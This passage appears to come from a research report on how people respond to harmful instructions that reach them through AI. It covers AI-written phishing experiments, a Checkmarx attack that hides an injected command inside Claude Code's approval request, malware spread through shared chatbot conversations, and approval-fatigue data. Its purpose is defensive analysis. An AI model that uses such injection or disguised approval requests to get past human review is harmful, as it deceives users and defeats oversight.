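AISI suspended all internal access to Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two other Claude models when it discovered the July attack. It has since said that staff will have to justify internet access for each test, and that it is building finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also introducing checks that each task has a permitted solution, which would have caught the faulty prompt, and monitoring that can block an action during a test.

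The institute is also looking for incidents it may have missed. By the time of iTnews' report in August, the institute had scanned around 40,000 records of past tests, containing almost four million messages.

Anthropic has set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI did not take part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Stricter conditions may prevent another accident, but they could leave fewer independent organisations able to find this kind of behaviour before a model is released.

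AISI said in August that it intended to have METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently, and that the two organisations were still agreeing on the scope. METR does not appear to have published any findings from that review. METR's August report was about the hack of Hugging Face, and its later agreement with Anthropic covers that company's four incidents. Anthropic also planned to analyse AISI's records of Mythos 5, but had not finished as of September.

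## How often people follow harmful instructions that reach them through AI

In the UK case, a student and a maintainer recognised the malware and refused it, but a single case does not show how often people refuse. The best measurements come from experiments on phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to open a link, give away a password or install something. Researchers send test messages that link to a harmless page and count the clicks.

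### Phishing experiments in 2024 and 2025

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with human experts. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. In the automated group, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used that information to write a personal email.

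The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for both the human experts' email and the automated emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before sending. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from one-third to three-quarters. The AI emails clearly worked better than the ordinary one, but the experiment was too small to show they were as good as the experts'. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. An automated email cost about four cents, whereas the researchers needed about 34 minutes to do the same work by hand.

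In 2025, Reuters and Heiding tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Reporters used five chatbots to write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive people. Each volunteer received several of the nine. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports that the emails deceived 11% of the volunteers.

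No comparison group received emails written by people, so the test does not show whether AI made the emails more persuasive. For context, Reuters cites data from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send test phishing emails to their own employees. About 5.8% of those emails succeeded. But that is a share of emails, while the 11% is a share of people who had each received several, so each AI email may have been no more likely to succeed.

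### A larger experiment in 2026

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment with personalised AI emails. The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. For the personalised AI emails, small models running on the researchers' own hardware summarised web search results about each person, chose a suitable sender and wrote the message. A security researcher also wrote 100 personalised emails, spending up to seven minutes on each.

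| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0%, because for that group they divided by the number of emails sent. They conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Everyone who received a personalised email had information about them online, but most people who received generic emails did not. Among small control groups of people who did have such information, click rates for generic emails ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% and averaged about 6%, so personalisation by AI seems to have less than doubled the rate.

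The person's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's, probably partly because the models were weak, with at most 14 billion parameters. Czybik and colleagues chose them because a cautious attacker might avoid commercial services, which could detect the misuse. In a small separate trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles. The models also made poor use of long profiles. People with the most information online clicked least often, apparently because the emails they received were vaguer.

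The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, but this may not have mattered much, because the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

Stronger models may already write better phishing emails than experts. SecurityWeek reports that in experiments by the security company Hoxhunt, AI emails were 31% less effective than human experts' emails in 2023, but 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells anti-phishing training, so it has an interest in this result. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated AI emails based on social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails, although these ratings do not show whether people would click. All the click rates above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they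 may understate what an attacker could achieve in late 2026.

### From a click to running code

Clicking a phishing link usually only opens a web page. To infect the computer, an attacker must usually also get the person to download and run something, and the person may become suspicious at either step. None of the three phishing experiments measured how many people would have done both, so a software project cannot use their click rates to estimate how often a maintainer would run an agent's code.

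*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a study of romance scams, came closer to measuring this by asking people to install an app. In these scams, a criminal spends weeks gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the AI partner asked, 46% did so, compared with 18% when the human partner asked.

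Those percentages represent about ten people and four people. The AI partner recommended a productivity tool and the human partner a puzzle game, which may account for some of the gap. The volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the result is weak evidence of how people respond to a stranger's first message. But it suggests that an AI agent with time to build trust can get some people to install software.

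### Approval requests that hide a dangerous action

An attacker can also reach people through an assistant they already trust. *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop*, published in September 2025 by the software security company Checkmarx, describes an attack that makes an agent's approval request misleading.

In the demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to deal with a GitHub issue that contained an injection. Claude Code then requested permission to run a command. The visible part of the request described a sensible security fix, while the attacker's command was further up, out of view. The developer approved the request and the command ran, although it only opened a calculator. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack had also hidden the stolen messages from view in the confirmation box.

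Checkmarx reports that the request deceived every developer in its tests, but does not say how many took part. The attack did not always work, because the model's output varied.

Anthropic did not treat this as a vulnerability, because the attack works only if the user approves the command. It told Checkmarx that users are responsible for reading the whole request, including any part they have to scroll to see. Checkmarx called this position consistent but thought it would be little comfort to a developer who had fallen for the attack.

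In December 2025, Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* described a related weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which could display an outsider's text as part of its own formatting. An attacker could in principle use this to fake an approval request. In Checkmarx's test, however, the formatting appeared only after the user had answered, so it did not make the attack more dangerous. Microsoft closed the report without a fix, saying that the behaviour required several unusual actions by the user and was hard to reproduce, but it asked its engineers to consider making the display clearer.

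Checkmarx advises developers to keep requests short, make them visually distinct and check that any summary matches the command. It thinks a sandbox could be the best protection, but doubts that a coding agent would still be useful in one. AP2's trusted surface, which no language model controls, addresses the same problem for payments.

An approval request can also be uninformative when nobody has tampered with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 31 of them, the agent had asked the user to approve a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it accepts whatever the script contains.

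### Shared AI chats that install malware

ChatGPT and Grok let users publish a conversation as a web page. In December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated a Mac infected with Atomic Stealer, the password-stealing malware that the ClawHavoc skills also installed. According to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the investigators found neither the phishing email nor the fake installer they had expected.

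Attackers created one conversation with ChatGPT and another with Grok about freeing up disk space on a Mac, according to TechRadar's *New MacOS malware exploits trusted AI and search tools*. The conversations presented a command as a way to free up space, but running it installed malware. People could find these pages through an ordinary web search, and Huntress got the same results when it repeated the search.

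Another security company, Kaspersky, found a similar campaign aimed at people who wanted to install OpenAI's Atlas browser. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) explains that paid search advertisements led to what looked like an installation guide. The page was on ChatGPT's real website, but it was a conversation the attackers had shared.

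People often learn to spot phishing by checking a page's address, but that would not have helped here because the address was genuine. Defences against prompt injection would not have helped either, because the victim read the instructions and ran the command without using an agent. The Huntress case shows that at least one person did so, but not how many others closed the page, so it gives no success rate to compare with the phishing experiments.

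### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who receive many permission requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

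A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user should approve them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of requests, and a user who approves without reading will approve 100%. The two rates are almost the same, even though only the first user is protected from dangerous requests.

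To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they thought was a coding study. At some point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing harmful would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session, but only about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

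Anthropic tested the same commands on auto mode, a classifier that checks an agent's actions in place of the user, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. The announcement does not give the number of harmless commands it would have blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also used the results to justify making auto mode the default for most of its customers.

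Developers may be more careful on their own computers than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Even so, the result weakens the answer Anthropic gave Checkmarx in 2025, because if about six in seven people approve a clearly dangerous command, few are likely to notice one that an attacker has hidden.

Users also avoid many permission requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had approved actions automatically. Some of them would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session.

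Reviewing code carefully does not seem to prevent developers from approving an agent's actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance.

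Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests, so this doesn't mean that knowledge makes people careless. However, the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, and the sample was not representative.

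### What human approval can stop

People seem better at noticing that an agent has misunderstood them than at noticing danger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take a particular action. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings may be more common. But a user who asked for a summary can easily see that sending an email was not part of the task, while judging whether a long command is safe takes expertise and attention.

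Approval can therefore stop an injected action that is clearly unrelated to the user's request, if the screen shows the whole action and its effects. It is much less useful when the action looks like a normal part of the task, as installing a helper program might, and it cannot help with anything the agent leaves out of the approval request or does without asking. Developers in the survey who inspected diffs, which show exactly what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve some risky actions, such as reading secrets and running destructive commands, without looking closely. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that people review more carefully when they have something concrete to check.

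Sending fewer approval requests should also help, but not enough on its own, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

A person can get better evidence about unfamiliar code by running it in a sandbox, as the student in the UK case did. This takes too long to do for every agent command, but it is practical for a pull request or a new skill. A harmless result does not prove the code is safe, because some malware behaves differently when it detects a test.

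Czybik and colleagues recommend planning for the mistakes people will still make, for example by applying least privilege and requiring a second form of login for important services. Despite its results, Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Such changes are usually rare enough to examine properly.
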